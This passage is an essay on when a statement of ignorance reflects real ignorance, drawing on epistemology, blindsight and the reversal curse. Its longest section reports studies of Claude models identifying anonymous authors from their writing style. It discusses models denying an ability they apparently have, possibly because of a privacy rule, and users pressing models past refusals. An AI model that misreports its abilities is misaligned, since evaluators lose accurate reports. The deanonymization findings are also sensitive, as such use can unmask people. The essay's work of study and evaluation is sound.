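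Their own account of the difference comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On this account, "know" is a capacity verb, used to say that someone is able to get things right, while "believe" is a tendency verb. Someone can have the capacity to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Likewise, Kate has the capacity to produce the date, but for a minute or so she lacks the usual tendency to rely on it. Harding and Sharadin's analysis of capabilities similarly separates whether a model would succeed if it tried from how often it tries.

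Rose and Schaffer first repeated the experiment, putting both questions to the same people, and just over half said that Kate knew the answer but did not believe it. They also asked some people what Kate herself would have thought, and 52 percent of them said she would have thought she neither knew nor believed it. Respondents evidently distinguished what Kate had in her memory from what she would say about it.

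Rose and Schaffer then changed the meaning of "believe" in the question. A belief can be occurrent, a thought that someone is consciously endorsing, or dispositional, information available to the mind. People believe that 7 + 5 = 12 in the dispositional sense even while asleep. In this sense, Kate's panic masked her belief without removing it, just as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. When the question specified that Kate "still held the information in her mind even if she could not access it", 61 percent credited her with both knowledge and belief.

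That wording nearly gives respondents the answer, since the story makes it plain that Kate still had the date somewhere in her memory. A subtler version added Dave, who had also studied but was sleeping through the exam, and asked about Dave's beliefs before Kate's. The question about Kate used the plain word "believe". The effect was weaker, but the most common response, from 47 percent, was still that she had both knowledge and belief. Surveys like these show how people use the words "know" and "believe", but they can't settle what knowledge is.

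The two camps differ less than their titles suggest about what a statement of ignorance shows, since both hold that Kate knew the date when she felt that she could only guess. In a 2013 blog post, *problematizing b condition on knowledge*, Schwitzgebel writes that the rival accounts widely agree that knowledge requires some psychological connection to the fact, but one weaker than a belief that guides everything a person does. If so, a person can know something while feeling that they do not.

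### When ignorance goes unnoticed

Many formal theories of knowledge leave no room for Kate. They include a principle called *negative introspection*, that whoever does not know something knows that they do not. With K for "she knows that" and p for any statement, it reads

¬Kp → K¬Kp

Its companion, positive introspection, says that whoever knows something knows that they know it:

Kp → KKp

Suppose a speaker says "I don't know" exactly when she knows that she doesn't know. With negative introspection, she would say it whenever she lacked the knowledge, and with positive introspection, she would never say it when she had the knowledge. With both, what she says would give an evaluator perfect evidence of what she knows. Both principles hold in Clara's two worlds in the masked-man puzzle, because the same worlds fit what she knows in either one.

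Nina, by contrast, has read in a reliable timetable that her train leaves at nine. In World A, the railway has since moved it to ten, and she has not heard. In World B, it still leaves at nine.

| World | The train leaves at | Worlds that fit what Nina knows | Does she know that it leaves at nine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the actual one) | Ten | A and B | No |
| B | Nine | B only | Yes |

In World A, Nina does not know that the train leaves at nine, because it doesn't leave then. To know that she does not know this, she would have to not know it in every world that fits what she knows. World B fits what she knows, and in World B she does know that the train leaves at nine. So in World A she does not know that she does not know, and negative introspection fails. This failure is ordinary, since anyone who mistakes a false belief for knowledge is in Nina's position.

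Positive introspection, the principle that people who know something also know that they know it, can fail too. Suppose a man can judge the height of trees by eye to within a metre, and he is looking at one that is 10 metres tall. For all he knows, it is anything from 9 to 11 metres, so he knows that it is more than 8. But if it were 9 metres, he could not rule out 8, and then he would not know that it was more than 8. He can't rule out 9 metres, so he doesn't know that he knows the tree is more than 8 metres tall.

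The British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people can be in almost any condition without being able to tell that they are. His example is someone who feels cold at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up too slowly to notice any change from one moment to the next. The argument also applies to ignorance. If a student learns a date so gradually that she cannot tell one moment from the next, she cannot always know when she does not know it.

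1. At the first moment she does not know the date, so by the supposition she knows that she does not.
2. Knowledge has to be reliable. If she already knew the date a moment later, she would then be almost as confident of her ignorance, and wrong. Her confidence at the first moment would be too unreliable to count as knowledge.
3. So a moment later she still does not know the date.
4. The same reasoning carries her from each moment to the next, and she never learns the date.

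But the student does learn the date, so the supposition is false, and at some moment she does not know the date and is not in a position to know that she doesn't. Critics have mostly attacked the second step. In *Luminosity Regained* (2008), Selim Berker points out that this step may fail for a state that depends partly on what a person believes about it, as feeling cold perhaps does. The objection is weaker for ignorance of a date, which depends on memory and on when the queen died as well as on what the student thinks of herself.

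In Williamson's argument, the unavoidable errors occur near the border between knowing and not knowing. Kate is not near that border, because she had recited the date that same day. Only experiments can show how often people or machines are badly wrong about themselves.

### Seeing without saying so

Some people with brain damage deny seeing things that they can locate or identify, a condition called *blindsight*. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient known as DB, who had a lesion in his right primary visual cortex. This area is the main entry point for vision from the left half of the visual field, and DB reported seeing nothing there. But when the researchers had him guess, he pointed to spots of light quite accurately, and he could distinguish lines of different tilts and an X from an O. He was surprised by his results and insisted that he had only been guessing.

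The most thoroughly studied patient is GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that GY says he has lost all the vision to his right and used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet in some conditions he is right almost 100 percent of the time about which way something on that side is moving.

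These abilities show up in a *forced choice*, a task in which the person must pick one of several given answers and cannot say "I don't know". In one version, the experimenter flashes a black disc during the first or the second of two short intervals, and GY has to say which. GY can do well at this while reporting that he was aware of nothing. On the standard reading, his reports are true and he discriminates without any awareness. Blindsight is famous because this reading suggests that people can act deliberately on what they see without being conscious of it.

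### Sensitivity and the threshold for "yes"

*Signal detection theory* describes a more ordinary way to get the same pattern of answers. The theory distinguishes between how well an observer can tell two situations apart and how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes".

Suppose that a woman is watching a screen for a faint flash, and that her visual system produces a reading each time. Without a flash the readings vary around 0, because nerve cells are noisy. With a flash they vary around 2. Both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, written d′, is her sensitivity, so here d′ = 2. She says "yes" if the reading is above some threshold c, which psychologists call her criterion. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value,

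chance of "yes" with a flash = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

chance of "yes" without a flash = 1 − Φ(c)

In a forced choice between two intervals, she can just pick the one with the higher reading, so her threshold plays no part. The difference between the two readings averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

chance of the right choice = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

The table compares a neutral threshold with a very cautious one.

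| Threshold | "Yes" with a flash | "Yes" without a flash | Right in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| c = 4 | 2% | 0.003% | 92% |

With the cautious threshold, she denies seeing 98 percent of the flashes, but 92 percent of the time she can still say when the flash came. Her eyesight is the same in both rows.

How strongly her "no" counts as evidence also depends on her threshold. A listener who starts at even odds that there was a flash and then hears her say "no" should put the chance that there was none at 84 percent if her threshold is 1, but at 51 percent, barely more than before, if it is 4. An experimenter who doesn't know her threshold can work out her sensitivity from her two rates of "yes", or give her the forced choice. Similarly, a person or a language model may say "I don't know" many times because of a high threshold for answering rather than a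 lack of information.

### Is blindsight only caution?

Phillips thinks blindsight is a case of this kind. In his view, patients such as GY have conscious vision in the affected area, but it is so degraded and so unlike ordinary sight that they don't acknowledge it. As a precedent, he cites early studies of subliminal perception, in which people complained that they could not see dim or distant stimuli and then guessed them well above chance. The psychologist Boris Sidis concluded in 1898 that each person contains a second, "subwaking" self that perceives what the first cannot. Later researchers offered a simpler explanation, that people saw the stimuli weakly and were reluctant to say so. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* sets out the same idea, that people who are unsure whether they saw something tend to answer that they did not.

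One finding seems to favour Phillips. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to report whether he was "aware" of a stimulus rather than whether he had "seen" it, his blind area almost disappeared from the resulting map. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, suggest another cause for this result. GY may have learned to notice side effects of the stimulus, such as his own eye movements. He would then know that something had appeared without consciously seeing what it was. This awareness could not explain how he tells one shape or direction from another.

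Michel and Lau's main evidence comes from an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who gave GY weaker stimuli on his good side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness in 43 percent of trials on the good side and 3 percent on the blind side. Tiredness or a cautious personality can't explain this difference, because it arose within one person during one experiment. GY was also just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so he was not generally more cautious about that side. But his high bets there matched his correct answers less well, so although he knew he was doing well overall, he was worse at telling which answers were right.

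Phillips can reply that GY used a different threshold on each side, either because what he saw on the blind side did not seem to him like seeing, or because he expected to be blind there. Michel and Lau doubt this, since people with normal sight find it hard to keep separate thresholds for separate places. They also argue that the threshold may lie within perception itself, so that a signal below it produces no experience, rather than in how someone chooses to answer. Signal detection theory alone isn't enough to distinguish a patient whose perceptual threshold is too high from one who is reluctant to say "yes", because both would give the same answers.

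The betting results make it hard to attribute everything to caution, though they don't prove that GY experienced nothing. An evaluator can leave that dispute open, because GY could do the task either way. If Phillips is right, GY's "I saw nothing" is false, and the self-knowledge assumption fails. If Michel and Lau are right, the statement may well be true, but the task did not require conscious sight, so the necessity assumption fails. GY's bets also suggest that "How much would you bet on your answer?" is a better question than "Did you see it?", because it revealed a good deal of what he could do on the blind side, while the other revealed almost nothing.

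### Recognition that the patient cannot use

People with *prosopagnosia* cannot recognise familiar faces, although they may recognise the same people by voice. In 1984 the neuropsychologist Russell Bauer tested a patient known as LF with a method borrowed from lie detection. He showed LF a familiar face and read out five names, one of them correct, while electrodes measured changes in how well LF's skin conducted electricity, which are a sign of arousal. The response was strongest at the correct name for about three faces in five, compared with the one in five expected by chance. A year later, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported that two patients with prosopagnosia had frequent, large skin responses to the faces of people they knew, but not to those of strangers.

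Unlike DB, LF did no better than chance when he had to choose an answer himself, in his case from five names. Some part of his nervous system had registered who the person was, but he could not use that information to answer. His "I don't know" was therefore an accurate guide to his ability to name the person in a photograph, and an evaluator who recorded the same would have been right. Bauer could have picked out many of the names from the electrode readings, but then Bauer and the electrodes would have been doing part of the task. Some language models also hold facts that they fail to produce when asked.

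A forced choice is therefore a fairly good test of whether caution explains a denial. DB and GY did well when they had to choose, so the information was available to them for that purpose. LF did not do well when forced to choose.

### Knowing and guessing well

Philosophers generally agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. In the long run, his guesses will be right only half the time. The woman watching for flashes, however, guesses right 92 percent of the time because of information from her eyes.

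Even so, she may not know when the flash came. Knowing something ordinarily requires having settled the question, not just thinking one answer more likely. A football fan may correctly judge that the home team will probably win without knowing that it will. If the woman's readings in the two intervals were nearly equal, she may lean only slightly towards the first. Her "I don't know" is then a sincere and true statement about this one answer. She can still do the task, because her leaning will usually be right over many attempts.

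Her "I don't know" can still be a useful warning to someone who relies on her that she can't vouch for a particular answer. The warning matters little to a researcher who will average over thousands of trials, but a great deal to a sailor who wants to know whether he just saw a lighthouse. Her 92 percent shows that she can be right nine times out of ten, but it doesn't show that she can answer only when she is right and pass otherwise. GY's bets suggest that he would have had trouble doing that on his blind side.

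The number of attempts an evaluator needs to separate skill from luck depends on the kind of question. Someone choosing at random between two answers has about a one in eighteen chance of getting at least eight out of ten questions right, but less than a one in a billion chance of getting at least eighty out of a hundred right. Jean and Kate had to supply a year without a list of options. Someone who knew only that Elizabeth died in the seventeenth century would have had a one in a hundred chance of guessing 1603, so even a single correct date is fairly good evidence that a student once learned it.

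## Claude, asked who the user is and asked who wrote the text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from an unpublished draft into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who had written them. The draft was about a foreign political comedy and did not mention her. Claude replied that the most likely author was Kelsey Piper. She had been running a similar test privately with 1,000 words of her unpublished writing. In a 17 April post quoted by SFist (2026), she said that models generally gave wrong but flattering answers.

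Piper then tried writing that was less like her columns. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, her own account of the tests, gives these answers:

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Kelsey Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Report on a pupil's progress | Kelsey Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Ursula Vernon |
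| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Kelsey Piper | K.J. Parker | not given |
| College application essay | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | not given |

She had never published film reviews or fiction, and the college essay was 15 years old. A week earlier the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, had attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer.

Claude might have got Piper's name from somewhere other than the text. To rule this out, she used incognito mode, with memory off and no personal details in her account. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper through the API, which lets programs call a model without the chat application. The precaution was sensible, given an early run described in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). In that run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quoted the account holder's email address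 while attributing a text that this person had written.

Some users call the ability "truesight". *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark to measure it, explains why a language model would acquire it without anyone intending it to. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which depends heavily on who is writing. A model that can tell an economist from a schoolchild, or one blogger from another, predicts that token better.

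Columnist Megan McArdle tested Opus 4.7 for the Washington Post's opinion section, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her results. She gave Claude shorter and shorter passages to see how few words it needed to identify her. It needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she began almost 20 years earlier, 1,132 of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 of her mother's eulogy, after she removed some of the more specific biographical details. These are the shortest passages that worked, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude would identify her from passages of that length.

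Järviniemi also counted failures in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, where he tested Claude on two short messages he had sent to friends, translated from Finnish. He puts the success rate at around 50 percent. In a run of 30 attempts, Claude answered "Olli Järviniemi" 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once and "Kaj Sotala" 17 times. Sotala is another Finn who writes on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In one of the two messages, Järviniemi mentions an easier version of the task, in which he gave Claude a list of about twenty Finns and asked which of them had written a text. He calls this trivial for Claude but gives no figures there.

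We should expect the list to help. Suppose the real author is 1,000 times as likely to produce a given text as any other candidate. With twenty equally likely candidates, the text raises the odds on the real author from 1:19 to 1,000:19, a probability of about 98 percent. With a million candidates, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.1 percent. A model could therefore be right to say that it can't name the author and still pick the author from a short list almost every time.

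### A user whom Claude said it did not know

Piper and McArdle are well known, and Claude's training data must contain a great deal of their work. Stevens (2026), a self-described very minor internet personality, repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* and described the result as a contradiction, since Claude says it doesn't know who Stevens is but reliably identifies Stevens from writing.

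Stevens cleared all custom instructions, changed the account name to "Unknown Visitor" and opened an incognito chat. When Stevens asked what it knew about the user, Claude said it knew nothing. In a separate chat, Stevens gave Claude a sample of two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu sweep, a way of toppling a kneeling opponent. Stevens had written them the day before and believed that the training data contained perhaps three passing comments linking Stevens with the sport. Stevens told Claude that it had consistently identified the same user in earlier tests, and that another Claude had just done so from the conversation the sample came from. Stevens then asked what Claude could tell about the user without searching the internet.

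Claude gave Stevens's name, but it did not when given the introduction without the two paragraphs. Some other people had to encourage Claude before it would guess. Stevens thought this was because Claude was reluctant to invade privacy and strongly believed that it could not do the task.

The result was hard to reproduce. Stevens's success rate fell from at least 90 percent one day to about 15 percent the next, for no reason Stevens could find. One person who tried the same jiu-jitsu text got the names of better-known writers, and another got Stevens's name only after telling Claude that the author was British. People who tried their own writing had mixed results.

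When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Stevens tried again with prompts as close as possible to the ones that had worked. The new model refused much more often, and when it guessed, it never named Stevens. Stevens concluded that Claude no longer knew who the user was, but did not claim to know why. Stevens also asked for other people's results.

Readers disagreed about whether the ability was gone. One worried that Anthropic was in effect training its models to pretend not to know who they were talking to. Another thought such a rule might be good, since without it an official in an authoritarian country could unmask a dissident by pasting in an essay. A third needed four rounds of persuasion before Opus 4.8 would guess at all, and its first twenty names were wrong, though the same model had earlier identified this writer from 500 words. Someone else drew the opposite lesson from Stevens's,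 arguing that if post-training can change the results this much, earlier models may have had the ability long before anyone noticed.

### Three questions about one person

Claude's denial and its correct answer did not contradict each other. Answering "What do you know about me?" requires identifying the user by account or acquaintance, while answering "Who wrote this?" requires identifying the writer by style. Stevens also asked the two questions in separate chats. In the first, Claude had no name, no memory of earlier conversations and no writing sample beyond the few words in the chat. Its statement that it knew nothing about the user was true, just as a handwriting expert can truthfully say she doesn't know who sent a letter she hasn't seen.

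An evaluator who concluded from that statement that Claude could not identify its users would be wrong because of the equivalence assumption. The self-knowledge assumption would be at fault only if Claude saw the two paragraphs, said it could not tell who wrote them, and then named Stevens. Stevens's remark that Claude believes it can't do the task suggests that this happened to some people, but there is no count of those cases.

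"Who is Patrick Stevens?" is a third question. To answer it, a model has to supply facts about a person from a name, whereas to identify an author it has to supply a name from a text. In practice the two abilities are closely linked, though a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Reasons to doubt the early reports

If a thousand people try this and ten succeed, those ten are the most likely to write about it. One reader raised this objection to Stevens's post and asked for a test on at least several dozen writers. The people who reported success were mostly journalists, bloggers and AI researchers with a lot of published writing. When Piper tried text by friends who publish little under their own names, Claude failed to identify them.

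But it did guess Piper, along with another member of the same private channel, as the author of a friend's messages. Piper found this uncanny, because both were close friends of the real author. It also weakens her main result, because the name "Kelsey Piper" is strong evidence that Claude recognised her only if Claude rarely gives it for other people's writing, and her friends write somewhat like her. Järviniemi found a similar bias with a message that contained one uninformative sentence, about a topic that had come up in a discussion with the writer's mother. When Claude was willing to guess, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander. A model that always guesses famous bloggers will sometimes be right when a famous blogger tests it, even if it doesn't recognise the writing.

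Topic also matters. Järviniemi's two messages revealed that their author was a Finn testing whether Claude could identify people, and few people fit that description. An Estonian commenter on that post kept one message fixed and varied the other. With two versions, Claude answered "Kaarel Hänni" seven or eight times out of ten. With a third, which mentioned a training programme in AI safety, it answered "Rauno Arike" seven times out of ten. Claude was probably using style as well. Järviniemi shortened an English text on the philosophy of science until Claude stopped recognising him, and its success fell from 6 in 12 to 0 in 12 when he removed one awkwardly built sentence that added little to the topic.

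A reader of The Argument proposed another explanation, that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on records of Piper playing this game, so the model associated guessing authors with her. This would also explain why it named her as the author of a friend's messages, but not how a model could name people who had never played.

### Fifteen thousand reviews

Desai and colleagues answered most of these doubts in November 2026. Their largest set of texts was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Each model received one review through an API, with no web access, tools or list of candidates, and had to name the author.

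Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released that month, named the correct reviewer for about 55 percent of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 49 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5 percent. The models could not have reached these scores by repeating a favourite name. The average reviewer wrote between four and five of the reviews, so a model that always gave the same name would typically be right about 0.03 percent of the time.

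The researchers also measured how often a model could identify a writer from the topic alone. They used other texts for this because the ethics approval for the ICML reviews did not cover it. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer for 2 percent of reviews when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and for 28 percent when given the review itself. Topic helped much more in identifying who wrote a paper. For 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named an author of 12 percent when given five keywords and asked who worked on the subject, 53 percent when given the title and abstract, and 76 percent when given the full text and asked who wrote it.

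These results hold mainly for people who post often or are widely read. On Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year, but for 2 percent of those by people with none. It named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of 4 percent of stories by writers with no profile there. The people who first reported the ability were therefore the kind of people it works best on.

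A model's failure to name someone also doesn't mean that a system built on it would fail, so the necessity assumption doesn't hold here. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent full internet access in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, and it identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision.

### Was the denial true?

When a model is shown a text and says it does not know who wrote it, the statement can be interpreted in at least three ways. It may be true because the model could only guess. It may be false because the model could have named the author. Or the model may be claiming ignorance because it is following a privacy rule.

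The first reading fits many of these cases. Järviniemi's text made Claude think of the right person, but Claude gave the wrong name more often than the right one, so "I don't know" would have been a fair answer. Desai and colleagues asked each model how confident it was. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27 percent of the time. It gave a confidence of 25 percent or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were right. So if it had said "I don't know" for all the others, it would have withheld a correct name only about 7 percent of the time.

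A model's stated familiarity with a person also helped predict whether it could identify their writing. The researchers gave models only a name or username and asked how well they knew the person, on a scale from 0 to 3. When Opus 5.5 gave a Reddit account an average rating below 1.5, it failed to identify who wrote 805 of 840 comments. When the average was 1.5 or more, it failed on 224 of 397. By Bayes' rule, a low rating multiplies the prior odds of failure by about 4.6. It is therefore unusual, at least among Reddit users, for a model to name someone it claimed not to know, as happened to Stevens.

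To test the other two readings, an evaluator needs to ask the same model about the same text in more than one way. Desai and colleagues did this with Fable 5.2, using 500 published peer reviews and 500 Reddit comments. They used a short prompt asking who wrote the text and a long prompt asking for evidence, reasoning and a best answer even if the model was unsure. They sent both prompts through the API and through Claude Code. In Claude Code, they disabled the tools, replaced the usual instructions and removed the account's email address. Another model sorted the replies that named no one. It labelled a reply "can't identify" if Fable 5.2 wrote that any name would be a pure guess or an invention, and "declined" if Fable 5.2 gave a privacy, ethical or policy reason, or no reason.

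| Texts | Prompt | Route | Named someone | Named the author | Can't identify | Declined | Blocked or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Short | API | 294 | 128 | 168 | 22 | 16 |
| Reviews | Long | API | 442 | 134 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| Reviews | Short | Claude Code | 64 | 47 | 218 | 205 | 13 |
| Reviews | Long | Claude Code | 184 | 97 | 32 | 268 | 16 |
| Reddit | Short | API | 296 | 157 | 126 | 77 | 1 |
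| Reddit | Long | API | 480 | 181 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Reddit | Short | Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 23 | 443 | 0 |
| Reddit | Long | Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 9 | 199 | 1 |

The first two rows are the best evidence on the second reading. When the long prompt pressed for an answer, the number of "can't identify" replies fell by 140 and Fable 5.2 named 148 more people, but it got only six more right. If the model could already have named those authors, the number of correct answers should have risen much more. So for the reviews, Fable 5.2 was mostly right when it said that it could not tell. One reason is that AI-written text reveals little about the person who submitted it. In about half of the replies that named no one, Fable 5.2 said that an AI had written the review or helped with it, and the commercial detector Pangram labelled nearly all of those reviews as AI-written.

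On Reddit, the long prompt produced 184 more names, and the number of correct names rose by 24. Some of the additional names came from comments for which the model had first declined to give a name, so the counts don't show how many of its claims of inability were false. They also compare totals rather than tracking each text across the two prompts. The two samples overrepresent writers whom Fable 5.2 knew well, so the model looks better at naming people than it would on a random sample.

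The choice between the API and Claude Code affected the results more than the prompt did. With the short prompt, Fable 5.2 named the writer correctly for 157 Reddit comments through the API and for 22 through Claude Code. An evaluator who used only Claude Code would have measured a 4 percent success rate, although the same model with the same prompt reached 31 percent through the API. The low score in Claude Code came largely from refusals, most of them explicit. Of the 443 replies in which the model declined, 422 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person.

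### Cannot and should not

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sort refusals into those that concern what a model cannot do and those that concern what it should not do. They found that earlier classifications had concentrated on the second kind. Their own has 16 categories and lets one reply belong to several of them. This is useful for a reply such as "I'd rather not guess, because I might accuse the wrong person." It expresses a rule about harm, but the rule applies only because the model is unsure, so the reply says something about ability as well.

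Such a scheme relies on the developer's instructions, the request and the reply, so if a model follows a privacy rule by saying "I can't tell who wrote this", the reply could be mistaken for inability. This might have happened in some of the reviews that went through Claude Code. With the short prompt, Fable 5.2 said "can't identify" 50 more times in Claude Code than through the API, and it gave 81 fewer correct names. But it also openly declined 183 more times, which could account for all the missing names.

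The third reading has clearer support when Claude admits that it is following a rule. Claude was reluctant to identify a student applying to college, but it named her when Piper used a stronger prompt. Its refusal hid an ability, but Claude had not claimed that it didn't know.

Opus 4.8's results are harder to interpret. A privacy rule would explain why it refused more often, but not why its guesses were wrong. Perhaps further training had weakened the ability, or had taught the model to offer a harmless name. Or perhaps nothing had changed and Stevens was just unlucky. If the chance of success was still 15 percent, as on the second day with Opus 4.7, ten guesses in a row would be wrong about one time in five. Later Claude models have the ability, but that doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 had it.

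### A better test

*Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, which its author had not begun to build. It would make models choose from a set of options, because they "may know things they won't say", or read the probabilities they assign to each option, where these are available. It would also test each text with names and places masked, with sentences shuffled, or in paraphrase, to show which clues the model needs. The texts would come from two groups, published writers and recruited writers with no public work. The benchmark would compare the models' scores with those of random guessing, older statistical methods of attributing texts, and people.

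The proposal deliberately excludes Piper's question, which was who wrote a text when no list of candidates is given. It also excludes a model's willingness to reveal what it infers about people in ordinary conversation. That makes sense for measuring the ability, but a test of the denial has to include both. For each text, an evaluator could ask in separate chats whether the model can tell who wrote it, who its best guess is, and which of twenty listed people is the author. If the model answers the first question by saying it doesn't know, its other two answers help show whether to believe it.

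The other nineteen candidates would need to resemble the author in nationality, subject and fame, since a list of twenty Finns is easy if only one of them writes about AI. The evaluator should also test texts by all nineteen to find out how often the model attributes their work to the author. Because of what happened to Stevens and in Claude Code, the evaluator should repeat each question on different days and by different routes. Someone other than the writers should choose who takes part.

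None of this would reveal whether post-training had taught the model to deny the ability. To test that, an evaluator could give a model's published base version a blog post followed by the words "Posted by", then compare the most probable names with the finished assistant's answer when asked who wrote the post. It is hard to find a published model that is good enough at identifying authors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only such model that Desai and colleagues tried on authors, named 5 percent of the ICML reviewers, so any denial would hide little ability.

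## Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and other facts that models hold but fail to produce

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it said it did not have that information. An evaluator who asked only the second question would have recorded that GPT-4 did not know how the two were related. The equivalence assumption would again have led to the error, but for a different reason. E330 and citric acid are two names for one compound, whereas Cruise and Pfeiffer each go by a single name in both questions, and GPT-4 could connect them only when given Cruise's name.

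In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this example to illustrate the general weakness named in the title. A language model that has learned "A is B" from its training data does not automatically learn to answer "A" when asked about B. To test GPT-4 on real facts, they asked it for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It was right 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each of these parents. Because it might name a sibling of the celebrity, they asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33 percent of the pairs.

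The gap is wider than these two percentages suggest, because the 79 percent covers all the parents GPT-4 was asked to name, while the 33 percent covers only the pairs for which it had named the parent correctly. For two thirds of those pairs, it failed to name the child in ten attempts.

The reversal curse may not explain all of these failures. A parent may share a name with many other people, which makes the reversed question harder for anyone. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, and Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 may have applied this too broadly by avoiding some questions about celebrities' parents. Its claim of ignorance would then come from a rule, as with some of Claude's refusals to name an author. To check, the researchers tested base models from Meta's Llama-1 family, which had no assistant training. These were also much better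 at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain some of GPT-4's failures.

### Invented people

Only OpenAI could know what GPT-4's training data contained about Pfeiffer. Berglund and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with invented people. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came before the description for some of these people, and always after it for others. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 answered new questions correctly.

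| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers also found that when they gave the model a description that had always followed the name in training, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a name picked at random from the training set. But when they put the statement itself in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse it almost every time. GPT-3 could therefore draw the inference, but training on the statement in one direction had not enabled it to produce the answer in the other.

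The likely reason is that developers train most language models to predict each token from the ones before it. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, written p(B | A). The reversed question depends on p(A | B), which this training does nothing directly to raise. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, describe the result as a gap between storing a fact and making it accessible.

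They study masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a text and have much less trouble with reversed questions. In a simplified model with one layer, the support that a word B in position j gives to the answer A in a blank at position i is

αᵢⱼ × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is the strength of the stored link from B to A, which is the same wherever the two words stand. αᵢⱼ is how much the blank attends to B's position. Training the model to fill in "___ is B" with A increases Y(A, B). The reversed text "B is ___" uses the same link with a different α, so the training also helps the model fill in A there, as long as the blank still attends enough to B. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores for the two orders tend to rise and fall together. But when a model that predicts from left to right learns "A is B", it strengthens the link from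 A to B and not the link from B to A. The reversal curse is therefore partly a product of the training method.

People have a similar but milder difficulty, since most find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as GPT-3's.

### Empty shelves and lost keys

The invented facts came from a small fine-tuning run. A large model may have read about a real person thousands of times in both orders, so its failure to answer a reversed question could mean either that it never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case an empty shelf and the second a lost key, and tries to distinguish them in 13 models. The distinction matters to an evaluator because a better prompt might help a model recall a fact it has stored,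 but not one it never stored.

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. For each fact, a language model with access to Google Search wrote ten questions. They discarded any fact if one of its questions was ambiguous or had several right answers. For example, a question asking which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival also named the director, so that only one answer would be right. This largely removes the problem of parents who share a name with other people.

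Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Two of the ten questions test *encoding*, which is whether the model has stored the fact at all. Both begin with the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the answer. One stops in mid-sentence for the model to continue, and the other replaces the last sentence with a question. A model encodes a fact f if it gets more than half marks on at least one of them:

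∃q ∈ E(f): g(q) > 0.5

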